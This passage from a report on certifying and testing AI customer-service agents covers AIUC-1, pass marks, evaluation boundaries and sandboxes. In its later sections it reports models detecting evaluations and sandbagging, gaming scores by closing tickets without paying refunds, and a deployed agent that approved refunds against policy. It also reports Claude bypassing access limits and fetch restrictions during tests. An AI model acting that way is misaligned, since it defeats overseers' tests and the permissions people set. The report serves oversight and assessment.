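More important is what the companies left out. ElevenLabs and KPMG gave no failure rates with their figures, and AIUC's requirements contain no pass mark. Six failures in 5,835 tests would justify much more trust than 600, but a reader of Limebear's article can't tell which is closer to the truth. Nor can an outsider tell how bad a failure must be to cost a vendor its certificate. One wrongly paid $5 refund and one leaked customer database might count the same or very differently. (How much a test count can prove statistically also depends on how the tester chose the cases.)

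According to Limebear, the process produces pass and fail rates for each risk category, and the vendor receives an audit report with a full breakdown. A large customer can refuse to buy without seeing that report, but a small shop has less bargaining power and may have to rely on the badge alone.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this private. An attacker could learn from the exact prompts that defeated an agent, and under AIUC-1, vendors are supposed to restrict access to sensitive test records. But a pass mark and a failure rate for each category would help an attacker very little. AIUC also urged the Financial Stability Board to include the test method, the acceptance criterion, the findings and their severity in its case studies of AI in finance. AIUC could apply this good advice to the public summaries of its own certificates.

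### Which agent does the certificate cover?

By November 2026, certificate holders worked in customer service, law, accounting, software and property. KPMG's announcement names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable. Intercom, the company behind Fin, announced its certification separately. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced its certification in May. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BlackLine, a financial software company, had joined the holders in November. Other holders include ElevenLabs, UiPath, the customer service company Ada and the Italian property website Immobiliare.it.

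These companies differ widely in how they describe what was certified. KPMG names a single platform. Immobiliare.it's certificate covers one voice agent that answers property enquiries. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that UiPath's certificate covers agents "including those in" three of its products, but doesn't specify what else it covers. Intercom announced that Intercom itself was certified, which a hurried buyer could easily take to mean everything the company sells.

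Zeltser traces this looseness to the AIUC-1 standard. He objects that it doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which one to submit, and which tools, data flows and setting the audit will cover. The vendor also picks the audit firm. A company with five agents could certify the least risky one and put the badge on its home page.

AIUC's submission contains a partial answer, although AIUC didn't present it as a reply to Zeltser. It proposes that the Financial Stability Board define an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, "select, sequence, and execute actions". It also proposes a separate term, "agentic system", for everything around the agent, including its instructions, memory, tools, permissions and human overseers. The proposals are for the Board's glossary, however, and AIUC-1's requirements still contain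 no such definition.

Schellman offers a more practical safeguard. It says that when a company has several agents, scoping typically starts with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. This would prevent a company from getting certified by submitting only a low-risk agent, as long as auditors require it rather than just recommend it.

Even a perfect definition would help less than Zeltser's criticism implies, because the vendor could still choose which of its agents to certify. The better remedy is to publish the *evaluation boundary*, meaning the exact version, tools, data, users and uses the finding covers. For the refund agent, this might be a short public statement that AIUC tested the chat version, running on a named model, with access to order history and a $100 refund limit. The shop could compare that with what it had bought.

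Public records don't yet give that much detail. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes secure computing, began letting certified companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its public registry. The alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) describes AIUC-1 as covering "a specific AI system or product", but it doesn't name the UiPath product, its version or an expiry date. It gives 26 February 2026 as the date the entry was created or renewed, and labels the standard "v1.0". AIUC revises the standard every quarter and identifies its releases by date, so that label doesn't show which requirements UiPath met.

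In its submission, AIUC recommends a much fuller record for banks, with the configuration assessed, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, any open findings, the events that should trigger reassessment, and the system's current status. A registry with these fields would address most of Zeltser's complaint about scope.

Customers who build agents on ElevenLabs, a certified platform, start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, according to Limebear. The rest presumably depends on what each customer does with the platform. One customer, Immobiliare.it, went through its own certification, which took four weeks. A customer that advertised the platform's certificate as its own would be claiming too much.

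### A product, a management system or a company's controls

Buyers may also see two older credentials on the same vendor's website. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. SOC 2, governed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), is an auditor's report on a service provider's controls.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
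| What the assessor examines | An organisation's system for managing AI | A service company's general controls, such as data security | A specified agent or product |
| Who stands behind the assessor | Accreditation bodies | The AICPA | AIUC |
| Cycle | Three years, with annual checks | Annual, for one date or a past period | Annual audit, with quarterly tests |

For the shop with the refund agent, ISO/IEC 42001 would be evidence that the vendor assigns responsibility for AI risks and reviews them, and SOC 2 would be evidence that it controls access to its servers. Neither would show whether a customer can persuade the agent to refund a kettle that never broke. AIUC-1 comes closest to showing this, because testers have tried to make the agent misuse its payment tools.

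The older schemes have stronger institutions behind them. The people who write ISO/IEC 42001 are separate from those who certify against it, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published a further standard that sets requirements for the certifiers. That November, BSI (2025), a British certification body, announced that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service had accredited it for this work, in addition to its accreditation from the Dutch equivalent.

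AIUC, by contrast, writes its standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance alongside them, which raises a conflict of interest. Zeltser concludes that AIUC-1's claim to be a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality website, calls it an "attempt" at a standard and cautions that one small company drives it.

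Anyone can call a document a standard, and AIUC calls its own a "private assurance standard". Outside contributors, including the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE, helped to develop it. Their help may well have improved the requirements, but it doesn't replace accreditation, because advising on a text doesn't involve checking how its owner applies it.

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The combination makes sense for buyers, since an agent that resists every attempt to trick it is of little use if an intruder can get into the vendor's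 database. Working with a more established partner also lends AIUC some of the accountants' reputation.

Zeltser recommends asking whether a vendor holds both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, since ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation and AIUC-1 covers the agent. If a shop could have only one, AIUC-1 would probably be more useful for deciding whether to let this agent issue refunds, although it is less established, but only if the shop can see which agent the certificate covers and how that agent performed.

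### Expiry, renewal and a change of model

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months. To renew it, the vendor goes through another full audit of its technical, operational and legal controls against the version of the standard then in force. AIUC may revise the standard each quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, it merged two accountability requirements into others. Two vendors that earned their certificates six months apart may therefore have met different requirements.

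AI models can improve a lot in the twelve months before a certificate expires. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes in half of its attempts. At that rate, time horizons grow roughly tenfold in twelve months. If the best models had a time horizon of one hour on the day of the audit, their successors could have one of about ten hours by the day the certificate expired.

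METR's figure comes largely from software tasks and describes the progress of leading models, so a given refund agent won't necessarily become ten times more capable in a year. Its vendor might keep the old model because it is cheap and works well, but many vendors will upgrade. Fieldguide, which holds a certificate, cites constant changes to models and prompts as a reason for repeated tests. By autumn, a certificate from January may be based on tests of a model that the vendor has replaced.

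The January tests can't show whether the new model is safer. It might be, since newer models can be better at spotting hidden instructions, but it might also find ways of getting a refund approved that its predecessor would never have tried.

Quarterly tests shorten the gap. At METR's rate, the time horizon of the best models grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, compared with ten in a year. AIUC also updates its tests as new attacks appear, so they cover recent attacks as well as older ones. If the vendor switched models in February, a March test would examine the new model, whereas an annual audit alone would not do so until the following January.

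Between quarterly tests, the vendor's own staff have to check changes to the agent. Under AIUC-1, the vendor must list the changes that need formal approval, such as a new model, a material change to the agent's main instructions or the removal of a safeguard. It must then test the changed system internally before release and have a named person sign it off. But the requirements don't oblige the vendor to send a new model to an outside tester before the next quarterly round. If the vendor replaces the model the day after a test, the agent could run for almost three months before anyone outside the company tests the new one.

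AIUC gives banks stricter advice. Its submission recommends that certain changes should by themselves trigger a reassessment of whatever they affect. The first change it lists is a change to the underlying model or its version. AIUC could add the same trigger to its certificates. This would burden vendors that upgrade often, and some might delay useful security improvements to avoid another round of tests. A short test limited to the affected risks, which AIUC prefers to a full reassessment where possible, would reduce that problem.

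The quarterly tests also don't cover most of the standard. They check how the agent behaves, while the auditor reviews staff access rights, failure plans and data policies only once a year. A vendor could let its access reviews lapse between audits without a tester noticing. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers may never see the quarterly results. He advises them to ask for evidence from the latest retest.

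Even if an agent passed last week, the shop using it may have changed it since. The shop can connect it to another database, rewrite its instructions or raise the refund limit from $100 to $5,000. AIUC accepts that a vendor's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured the agent properly, and it recommends that banks check each use for themselves. A shop that raises the refund limit should also check the agent before letting it pay larger refunds.

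## How is an agent judged fit for a particular job?

Even if the refund agent is already certified, the shop needs its own suitability assessment, because the certifier did not test the agent with the shop's customers, prices or returns policy. Large suppliers now sell agents for this job. Amazon's cloud division has given its customer service agents tools that predict returns and process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

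### Why fitness depends on the setting

Suppose two shops buy the same refund agent, running on the same language model with the same benchmark scores. One shop sells $40 kettles and lets the agent see only the order in question. The other sells $3,000 watches and lets the agent edit customer accounts. If the agent tends to accept customers' claims that a parcel never arrived, the kettle shop loses a few kettles, while the watch shop could lose more in a day than the kettle shop does in a year.

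The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that adopt agents, also says that an agent's risk depends on its authority, such as whether it can send messages outside the company, alter records or trigger payments. It links many real failures to poor integration, poor workflow design or loosely defined authority.

An assessor should therefore examine a service in use. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply to "a defined AI-enabled service or decision process" and never to a developer, model family or brand in general. In their example, one model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation.

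They also list what the record of a finding should specify. These items together make up the evaluation boundary, and the finding applies only inside it. The kettle shop's record might look like this.

| What the record specifies | Possible entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| System, version, components and integrations | Chat version 4.2 on a named model, connected to the order database and a payment tool |
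| Purpose, permitted and excluded uses, and environment | Refunds of up to $100 on orders from the shop's own website; no exchanges or telephone calls |
| Users, people affected, and who decides | Customers with an order number; staff decide anything above $100 |
| Data and tools that influence the result | Order history, delivery records, customers' photos, the returns policy |
| Controls that the finding covers | A limit built into the payment tool, a daily spending cap, a log of every action |
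| What the assessor left out, and how that limits the finding | The card processor's own security; messages in languages other than English |

Kalkar and colleagues add that a finding should not transfer automatically to another workflow, customer base, jurisdiction or group of users. If the kettle shop starts selling in Quebec, its English tests are poor evidence of how the agent will treat customers who write in French. If the vendor replaces the model, someone has to reassess the finding.

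Applying this rule literally would be very expensive. Correcting a typo in the agent's instructions creates a new version, and nobody would rerun thousands of tests for that. As with certificates, repeating only the tests that the change could affect would usually be enough. A new model could affect all of them, while a new greeting should affect few. Even then, a quick check is sensible because small changes of wording sometimes alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly.

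### From a job description to a set of tests

The assessment starts with a description of the job. In the World Economic Forum's playbook, this description is recorded in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a seven-part record of what one agent may do in one workflow. The company that will use the agent lists the agent's mission, the tasks outside its scope, the systems and data it touches, the situations in which it must call in a person, and the name of the person who owns the deployment.

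The company then lists the actions that could do real damage. Following the playbook, it notes why each one matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check applies and who approves it. The refund agent's list might include paying someone who never bought anything, paying the same claim twice and revealing another customer's address. It should also include refusing a valid refund, because otherwise an agent that refused everybody would get a perfect score.

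In one reported example of these dangers, a customer service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, according to an account from IBM vice-president Suja Viswesan in Digital Today.

Testers then need scenarios that could lead to each bad outcome. Old customer conversations are a good source because real people describe broken kettles in ways that a test writer would not invent. Testers should add cases with missing information, contradictory records or a payment tool that stops responding halfway through. They should also include cases where the customer is dishonest. The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* describes an example from Madhuri Chandoor, founder of PromptHalo, in which someone gets round a limit on each refund by making several smaller requests.

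In the kettle shop, a customer who wants $240 could ask for three refunds of $80. Each refund is below the $100 limit, so a tester who examines them one at a time will pass the agent three times. The test scenario has to cover the whole sequence, and the score has to depend on the total refunded.

Testers should also give the cases to the shop's own staff. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *Artificial intelligence—Agent capability grading and evaluation method* (2026), a draft standard, calls for data from the real setting and for comparisons with rival agents and human workers. An agent that wrongly pays 0.5% of claims would be an improvement if experienced staff wrongly pay 2%, but without that comparison its error rate might look alarming.

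### Pass marks, repeated runs and scoring

The shop should fix its pass marks before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieved. Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, companies also set thresholds during design, but they choose the numbers themselves. One way to choose them is to start from the losses the shop can bear.

Suppose the shop receives 20,000 refund requests a year and can afford to lose $2,000 a year on refunds it shouldn't have paid. With a limit of $100, it can afford 20 wrong refunds of the largest size each year, or 0.1% of requests. With a limit of $5,000, it can afford one every two and a half years, or 0.002% of requests, so the pass mark is fifty times stricter.

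Other failures need separate scores. The shop might tolerate no leaked addresses in the tests but accept an agent that refuses 3% of valid claims, since those customers can appeal to staff. If the scores were averaged, an agent could make up for leaking addresses by being polite.

The agent should also be tested on each scenario many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same message. An agent that handles a scenario correctly nine times out of ten will probably pass a single run, but has only about a 12% chance of passing twenty in a row. The playbook calls for repeatable performance across runs and for results tied to the exact configuration that produced them.

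Scoring has to cover both the outcome and the agent's conduct. An agent might pay a correct $40 refund but open three other customers' orders to find the right one, looking at private data it had no reason to see. A tester who checks only the shop's accounts will miss this, so the tester also needs the log of the agent's actions. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) is an economic analysis of who should control agents' use of online accounts. It argues that certification should require checking whether the agent stays within its authorised limits and leaves a record that others can review, as well as whether it finishes the task.

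Conduct scores also help the shop find the cause of a failure. An agent may follow every instruction and still refuse a valid claim because the delivery database is out of date. The remedy is then to update the database, since a different agent would make the same mistake.

With thousands of runs to score, somebody has to decide how much to automate, and the Shanghai draft offers three options. Software can score everything while people check the inconsistent cases and at least 10% of the routine ones. People can score everything, which the draft recommends for high-risk decisions. Or people and software can score separately, with experts settling the differences. For the refund agent, software can easily check whether a payment was above $100, but a person should probably judge whether a photograph shows a broken kettle.

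### A limited permission

An agent that does well in the assessment should get permission for a specific set of actions. The World Economic Forum's playbook sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The kettle shop might let the agent refund up to $100 per order and $1,000 a day on its own, require staff approval for anything more, and forbid it from changing the account that receives the money.

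The playbook calls for software outside the model to enforce such boundaries. This also leaves less to test. If the payment tool rejects any refund above $100, a few tests can confirm that the limit works, however persuasive the customer is. Most of the testing effort should go to decisions that take judgement, such as whether a kettle really arrived broken.

Busy staff stop checking what they approve, as people do with frequent consent prompts. The playbook suggests rotating the approvers and testing them with cases that have a known answer. For example, a shop could occasionally add an obviously invalid claim to the queue and see whether anyone rejects it.

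The first permission should be cautious. The playbook uses "promotion gates", conditions an agent must meet before it gets more authority. The kettle shop could raise the limit to $200 after three months if the agent has met the agreed marks and the responsible manager signs a new approval. Permission for one workflow doesn't carry over to another. In the World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (2026), the same agent can work under several profiles, depending on the workflow and its risk. The shop could let its agent pay refunds in chat but only draft replies to email complaints.

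### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the refund agent makes no mistakes in n tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set this probability equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, taking natural logarithms gives −np ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once in the n tests.

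The kettle shop wants a wrong-payment rate of at most 0.1%, so it needs about 3,000 tests without a wrong payment. With the $5,000 limit, it would need about 150,000. Few small shops could run that many realistic tests, and keeping the limit at $100 costs almost nothing.

ElevenLabs reported running 5,835 AIUC-1 tests on its voice agents but did not report how many they failed. If the agents passed every test, then by the same arithmetic the upper bound on their failure rate would be about 0.05%, or about 500 failures in a million similar cases.

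That figure pools every kind of risk. If the tests were split evenly over the 14 risk categories, each category had about 417 tests, and the bound for any one category is about 0.7%. A buyer who worries mainly about leaked data should use the figure for that category, since clean results in the other thirteen are weak evidence about it. A buyer who wants 95% confidence in all fourteen bounds at once has to allow for the chance of error in each, which raises each bound to about 1.4%.

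| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million similar cases at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 417 | 0.7% | 7,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 5,835 | 0.05% | 510 |

Failures raise the bound, but a few don't necessarily make the evidence useless. With six failures in 5,835 tests, the bound would be about 0.2%.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, that the scoring is correct and that the agent stays the same. Independence is easy to lose. For example, a tester who turns 100 situations into 3,000 tests by rewording each 30 times may learn little more than from 100 tests. In the worst case, the bound is 3% rather than 0.1%.

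Tests can fail to resemble real use when they leave out unusual customers. Suppose 1% of the shop's customers mix two languages in their messages, and the agent wrongly pays a fifth of their refund requests. That comes to 40 wrong refunds a year, twice what the shop can afford. If the testers wrote every case in standard English, the agent could pass all 3,000 tests and still have this fault.

Attackers cause a deeper problem because they choose their cases. Suppose each fresh attempt to trick the agent has a 0.05% chance of working. A program that makes 5,000 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse and share the wording that worked, and the agent may fail against it nearly every time, whatever its average failure rate was in the tests. The shop should therefore report attack test results separately, along with how much time and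 skill the testers had. It should also rely more on hard limits, which cap the loss even when an attack succeeds.

### What the published methods supply

No published method discussed here gives the kettle shop everything it needs, but each could help with part of the work.

For the job description, the shop could start with the Internet Society of China's *Requirements of artificial intelligent agent application scenarios based on large scale model* (2025). It covers ten types of agent, including those for finance, recruitment, marketing and customer service. This association standard, T/ISC 0094-2025, took effect on 26 January 2026 and is separate from China's national policy on agents. Its drafters came from a research academy, telecoms operators, carmakers and internet companies.

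The standard requires a customer service agent to work across several channels, answer questions with sources, recognise customers' emotions and turn conversations into work orders with an audit trail. It recommends but does not require automated quality checks and outgoing calls. Elsewhere it requires that people can interrupt a task and that the agent can detect prompt injection. It contains nothing about refunds. It also has no pass marks or minimum number of tests, so two assessors could follow it carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

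The Shanghai draft grades agents from L1, which carry out individual commands or preset steps, to L4, which coordinate work with other agents and people. It requires a task success rate of 85% for L2, 95% for L3 and 99% for L4. It describes L1 agents as succeeding less than 70% of the time, so an agent that succeeds 75% of the time fits neither L1 nor L2.

The draft recommends at least ten test items for each requirement and more for important ones. Ten items are too few to establish the higher success rates. An agent with a true success rate of 85% has about a 20% chance of passing all ten. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 tests without a failure. The draft has many requirements, so a full test set would contain far more than ten items, but most would test abilities other than the one being assessed.

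To earn a grade, an agent must also score above a pass line, which must be set at 80 points out of 100 or higher. The total can hide a serious weakness, although under the draft, testers should deduct points for harmful acts such as leaking private data. Testers may also decide in advance that unlawful conduct means automatic failure, and the shop should insist on this for a refund agent.

A higher grade isn't necessarily a better fit. The kettle shop wants an agent that follows a fixed returns policy, which is close to the description of L2. An L4 agent that sets its own goals and finds new tools might be worse for the job.

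*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers attack tests much more fully. Its writers, who work for China Mobile, submitted the July 2026 draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is a work in progress and has no official standing. It contains 55 metrics, of which 10 concern the underlying model, 14 its interactions, 9 its continuing operation, and 22 basic matters such as access control and memory. Each metric is the share of test cases that the agent passes, and a late response counts as a failure.

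Several of these metrics suit the refund agent well. One uses a five-round conversation that gradually leads the agent towards breaking its rules. Others check whether the agent acts without clear authority, whether its actions match what the user asked for, and whether it hands control to a person before a large transfer. The benchmark is about security, so it is much less useful for assessing whether the agent can tell if a customer deserves the refund.

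Testers combine the metrics into a score out of 100, with weights they can adjust for the type of agent. Strong results can again offset weak ones. With equal weights, an agent that failed every test on one of the 14 interaction metrics and passed everything else would still score about 98.

Han and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring a low-risk agent to have a score of at least 80 and no medium-risk or high-risk defects. But they define a high-risk agent as one with both a score below 60 and at least one high-risk defect, so an agent with a score of 98 and a high-risk defect fits none of the three levels. The sensible reading is that a high-risk defect makes an agent high-risk whatever its score, and the next version of the draft should make that explicit.

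The World Economic Forum's scheme is strongest on who may authorise what. The Forum earlier proposed an "agent card" that works like a résumé and covers seven dimensions of an agent, starting with its function (World Economic Forum, 2025). The 2026 profile adds the permissions, the person responsible and the evidence for release. It has no standard tests, so a careless company could fill in all seven sections and approve an agent on weak evidence.

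Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents separately for each task. Permission to compare products would not include permission to pay, and permission to summarise messages would not include permission to send them. Requirements would become stricter when an agent moves from handling information to taking action, and stricter still when the action is irreversible or involves significant sums. They support certification with an economic model and illustrative simulations, but these don't establish how many refund cases a tester should run.

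| Method | Most useful to the shop for | Pass mark | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Society of China | Listing what a customer service agent should do | None | No test method |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association | Building and scoring a test set | At least 80 points, plus success rates by level | Ten items per requirement are too few for its success rates |
| Han and colleagues | Testing resistance to attack | At least 80 points and no serious defects for "low risk" | Little on whether a refund is due |
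| World Economic Forum | Setting and recording authority | Chosen by the company | No standard tests |
| Zhang and Xu | Keeping permissions for different tasks apart | A risk threshold in theory | No test procedure |

The shop could use the Chinese standard as a checklist, model its test set on the Shanghai draft, borrow attack tests from Han and colleagues, and record the decision in the World Economic Forum's format. It would still have to choose its own sample sizes and pass marks.

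### How well do tests predict behaviour in use?

ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports on a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by the communications company Sinch, in which 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer service agent. The result shows that putting an agent into service doesn't prove it is fit for the job, but it is weak evidence about the value of testing. Some of the agents may have had hardly any tests, and a company may withdraw an agent because of its cost or because customers dislike it. A proper study of test validity would compare each agent's test scores with its later error rate at work.

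There are good reasons to expect a gap between an agent's test results and its performance in real use. Tests have to be repeatable, so Han and colleagues limit standardised tests to inputs that testers can control and reproduce. Real customers change their minds, send blurred photographs and give a different account a week later. The World Economic Forum's playbook says that a sandbox can't fully reproduce live conditions, and it recommends that companies keep monitoring agents after release. Kalkar and colleagues cite a related argument by Kroll and others that safety comes from interactions within the wider system of people and technology, so nobody can infer it from the model's performance alone.

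An agent can also score well without doing its task properly. Han and colleagues cite a NIST article entitled *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations*. If a test counts a refund case as solved whenever the agent closes the ticket, the agent can score well by closing tickets without paying the refunds. Checking the accounts and the action log together would expose this.

The hardest models to assess are those that detect signs of an evaluation and behave differently as a result, as some language models can. A refund test may contain many such signs, including round order numbers, a customer called Test User or a blatant trick. The playbook tells testers to allow for deceptive behaviour during evaluation and lists "strategic underperformance during evaluation" among the warning signs that call for immediate containment and investigation.

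An agent that underperforms on tests hides what it can do. For the kettle shop, it is more worrying if an agent does the opposite, following the refund policy strictly when it detects a test and loosely when it doesn't. If the agent can always tell the difference, more tests of the same kind won't help, because they will show only how it behaves when tested.

Testers can look for this by disguising some of the cases. They could give the agent 300 invalid claims with obvious signs of being a test and 300 matching claims written to look like ordinary customer messages. Suppose it wrongly pays none of the obvious ones and six of the disguised ones. If the disguise made no difference, the chance that all six errors would fall in the disguised group is about 1 in 64. This result would be a good reason to distrust the agent's earlier results, although the testers would still have to rule out simpler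 explanations, such as the disguised claims being harder to judge. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the agent might have recognized the disguised claims as tests too.

Evidence from real use avoids much of this difficulty. The playbook recommends repeating the original tests at intervals and having people who know the work examine how the agent behaves in service. The kettle shop could also have staff recheck a random sample of live refund decisions, including refusals. Such a sample includes unusual customers in their true proportion and has no artificial clues for the model to detect. Finding no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen decisions would be better evidence for a failure rate below 0.1% than finding none in 3,000 invented cases. The agent has to handle real money while the shop collects this evidence, so the shop should keep the $100 limit and the daily cap in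 place during that time.

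## What can a sandbox show, and who can run one?

Before the refund agent handles any real money, the kettle shop could test it in a *technical sandbox*, an isolated environment in which an agent can act without affecting real systems. Staff would connect the agent to a copy of the order database and a dummy payment tool that records each refund without sending it, then pose as customers.

Despite the shared name, a *regulatory sandbox* is something else, a supervised trial, usually with real customers, in which a public authority gives guidance or limited legal relief. A company applies for one because a rule blocks its product, or because it can't tell whether one does.

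Anyone with a server can run a technical sandbox, but a regulatory sandbox involves suspending a rule, which only the authority that enforces the rule can do. A vendor that says its agent "completed a sandbox trial" could mean a weekend on a closed machine or a year under a regulator's supervision, so a buyer has to ask which kind of trial it was.

### Isolation, and how it fails

In a technical sandbox, the shop can raise the refund limit to $5,000, crash the payment tool halfway through a refund or hide commands in a customer's photograph without anyone losing money. Unlike in a live trial, it can also reset everything and repeat the same day with one change, such as a different model, to find out what caused a failure.

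All this assumes that the test environment is isolated, which isn't always the case. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Models in cybersecurity tests are told to break into systems, so with an open connection they can attack real ones.

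Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude, the company's AI model, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

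Some of these cases aren't sandbox failures, because they come from Claude's ordinary work inside the company, where nobody had promised isolation. The evaluations among them gave Claude access to the live web, which makes any test a small deployment, and relied on Claude to respect the limits it met there. A better firewall would not have fixed that weakness.

Closed environments have faults too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal evaluations. In tests run inside the company's sandbox software, the reviewers found no model that had broken out to reach outside resources. They found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none compromised an outside system. Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and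 alerts a person. Anthropic is reporting on its own systems, though a company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left out the configuration mistakes.

Cutting off the web makes a test safer but less realistic. A shopping agent works on the open web, so a sealed test has to replace Amazon with a replica, which contains only the traps its builder thought of. One compromise is to let the agent read live pages but hold every form and payment for a person to inspect. Even that isn't completely safe, because opening a link can itself change something, such as unsubscribing someone from a mailing list.

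### What a private body can offer

A private operator can supply an isolated system, realistic data, simulated customers or sellers, and a final report, but it can't waive the law. If an industry association lets the refund agent serve real customers in a trial, and the agent refuses refunds that consumer law guarantees, the shop has broken the law just as it would have outside the trial.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, made this distinction when it planned its own sandbox in 2015. It suggested that industry set up a "virtual sandbox", where firms could share data and try out products without real customers. It also suggested a "sandbox umbrella", a non-profit company that would hold an FCA authorisation and let small firms offer services under it. The umbrella is about as far as a private body can go, because it could share a permission that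 the FCA had given it, under the FCA's supervision, but could not create one. Private firms can also support a sandbox that a regulator runs. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, supplies computing power for the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which opened to firms in 2025.

Researchers can run a simulated market without a regulator. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released one called Magentic Marketplace, in which customers' agents buy from sellers' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Testing one shopping agent against a fixed list of products could easily miss this, because every offer is there from the start. The result applies to the models of 2025, and newer ones may choose better. The result also doesn't clear any agent for use in a real shop, since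 Microsoft has no authority to do that and didn't claim any.

The state is much more involved in Singapore's AI assurance sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation runs it with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the national communications and media regulator. The foundation is IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, according to *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (Siew, 2025). The sandbox began as a pilot in February 2025, and by May the organisers had paired 17 companies deploying AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, the AI Verify Foundation reports. In July it became a continuing scheme and expanded to cover agents and risks such as data leaks and prompt injection.

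A company that joins gets advice on what to test and how, and an introduction to a tester. The tests cover the company's application, not the language model underneath it. TechNode Global reported that risks in the pilot depended on the industry, use, culture and language. The Singapore Economic Development Board said human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

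The sandbox's stated aims do not include legal relief, and the foundation lists breaches of industry regulations among the problems participants should consider when designing their tests. The government plans to use the results in its policy guidance and to develop accreditation for testers, according to MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025). A good result is therefore the finding of a private tester whom the state introduced, and does not mean that the state has approved the product.

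In another Singaporean trial, which began in August 2025, IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency and the government's technology agency worked directly with Google for about four months to study agents that operate a computer. They picked three uses with different levels of risk, including checking the quality of government digital services, according to the Cyber Security Agency's *AI Agents*. The results, published in May 2026, showed strong potential for automation and citizen services but also risks in oversight, cybersecurity and privacy, according to *AI Agents Sandbox*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. A joint trial lets officials see how agents behave before writing rules for them. It also gives one developer early influence over what officials learn, so they would do well to repeat the trial with Google's competitors.

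### From the FCA to the AI Act

The FCA opened its regulatory sandbox in 2016. Firms could test a product on a limited number of real customers, and the FCA could offer a restricted authorisation, individual guidance, a waiver of one of its own rules, or a letter promising no enforcement action if the firm kept to the agreed plan. It could not waive rules that came from Parliament or the European Union. Many other regulators copied the idea, and the EU wrote it into Article 57 of the AI Act.

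Under that article, every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The deadline was 2 August 2026 but is now 2 August 2027, as the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* shows. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the delay on 29 June 2026.

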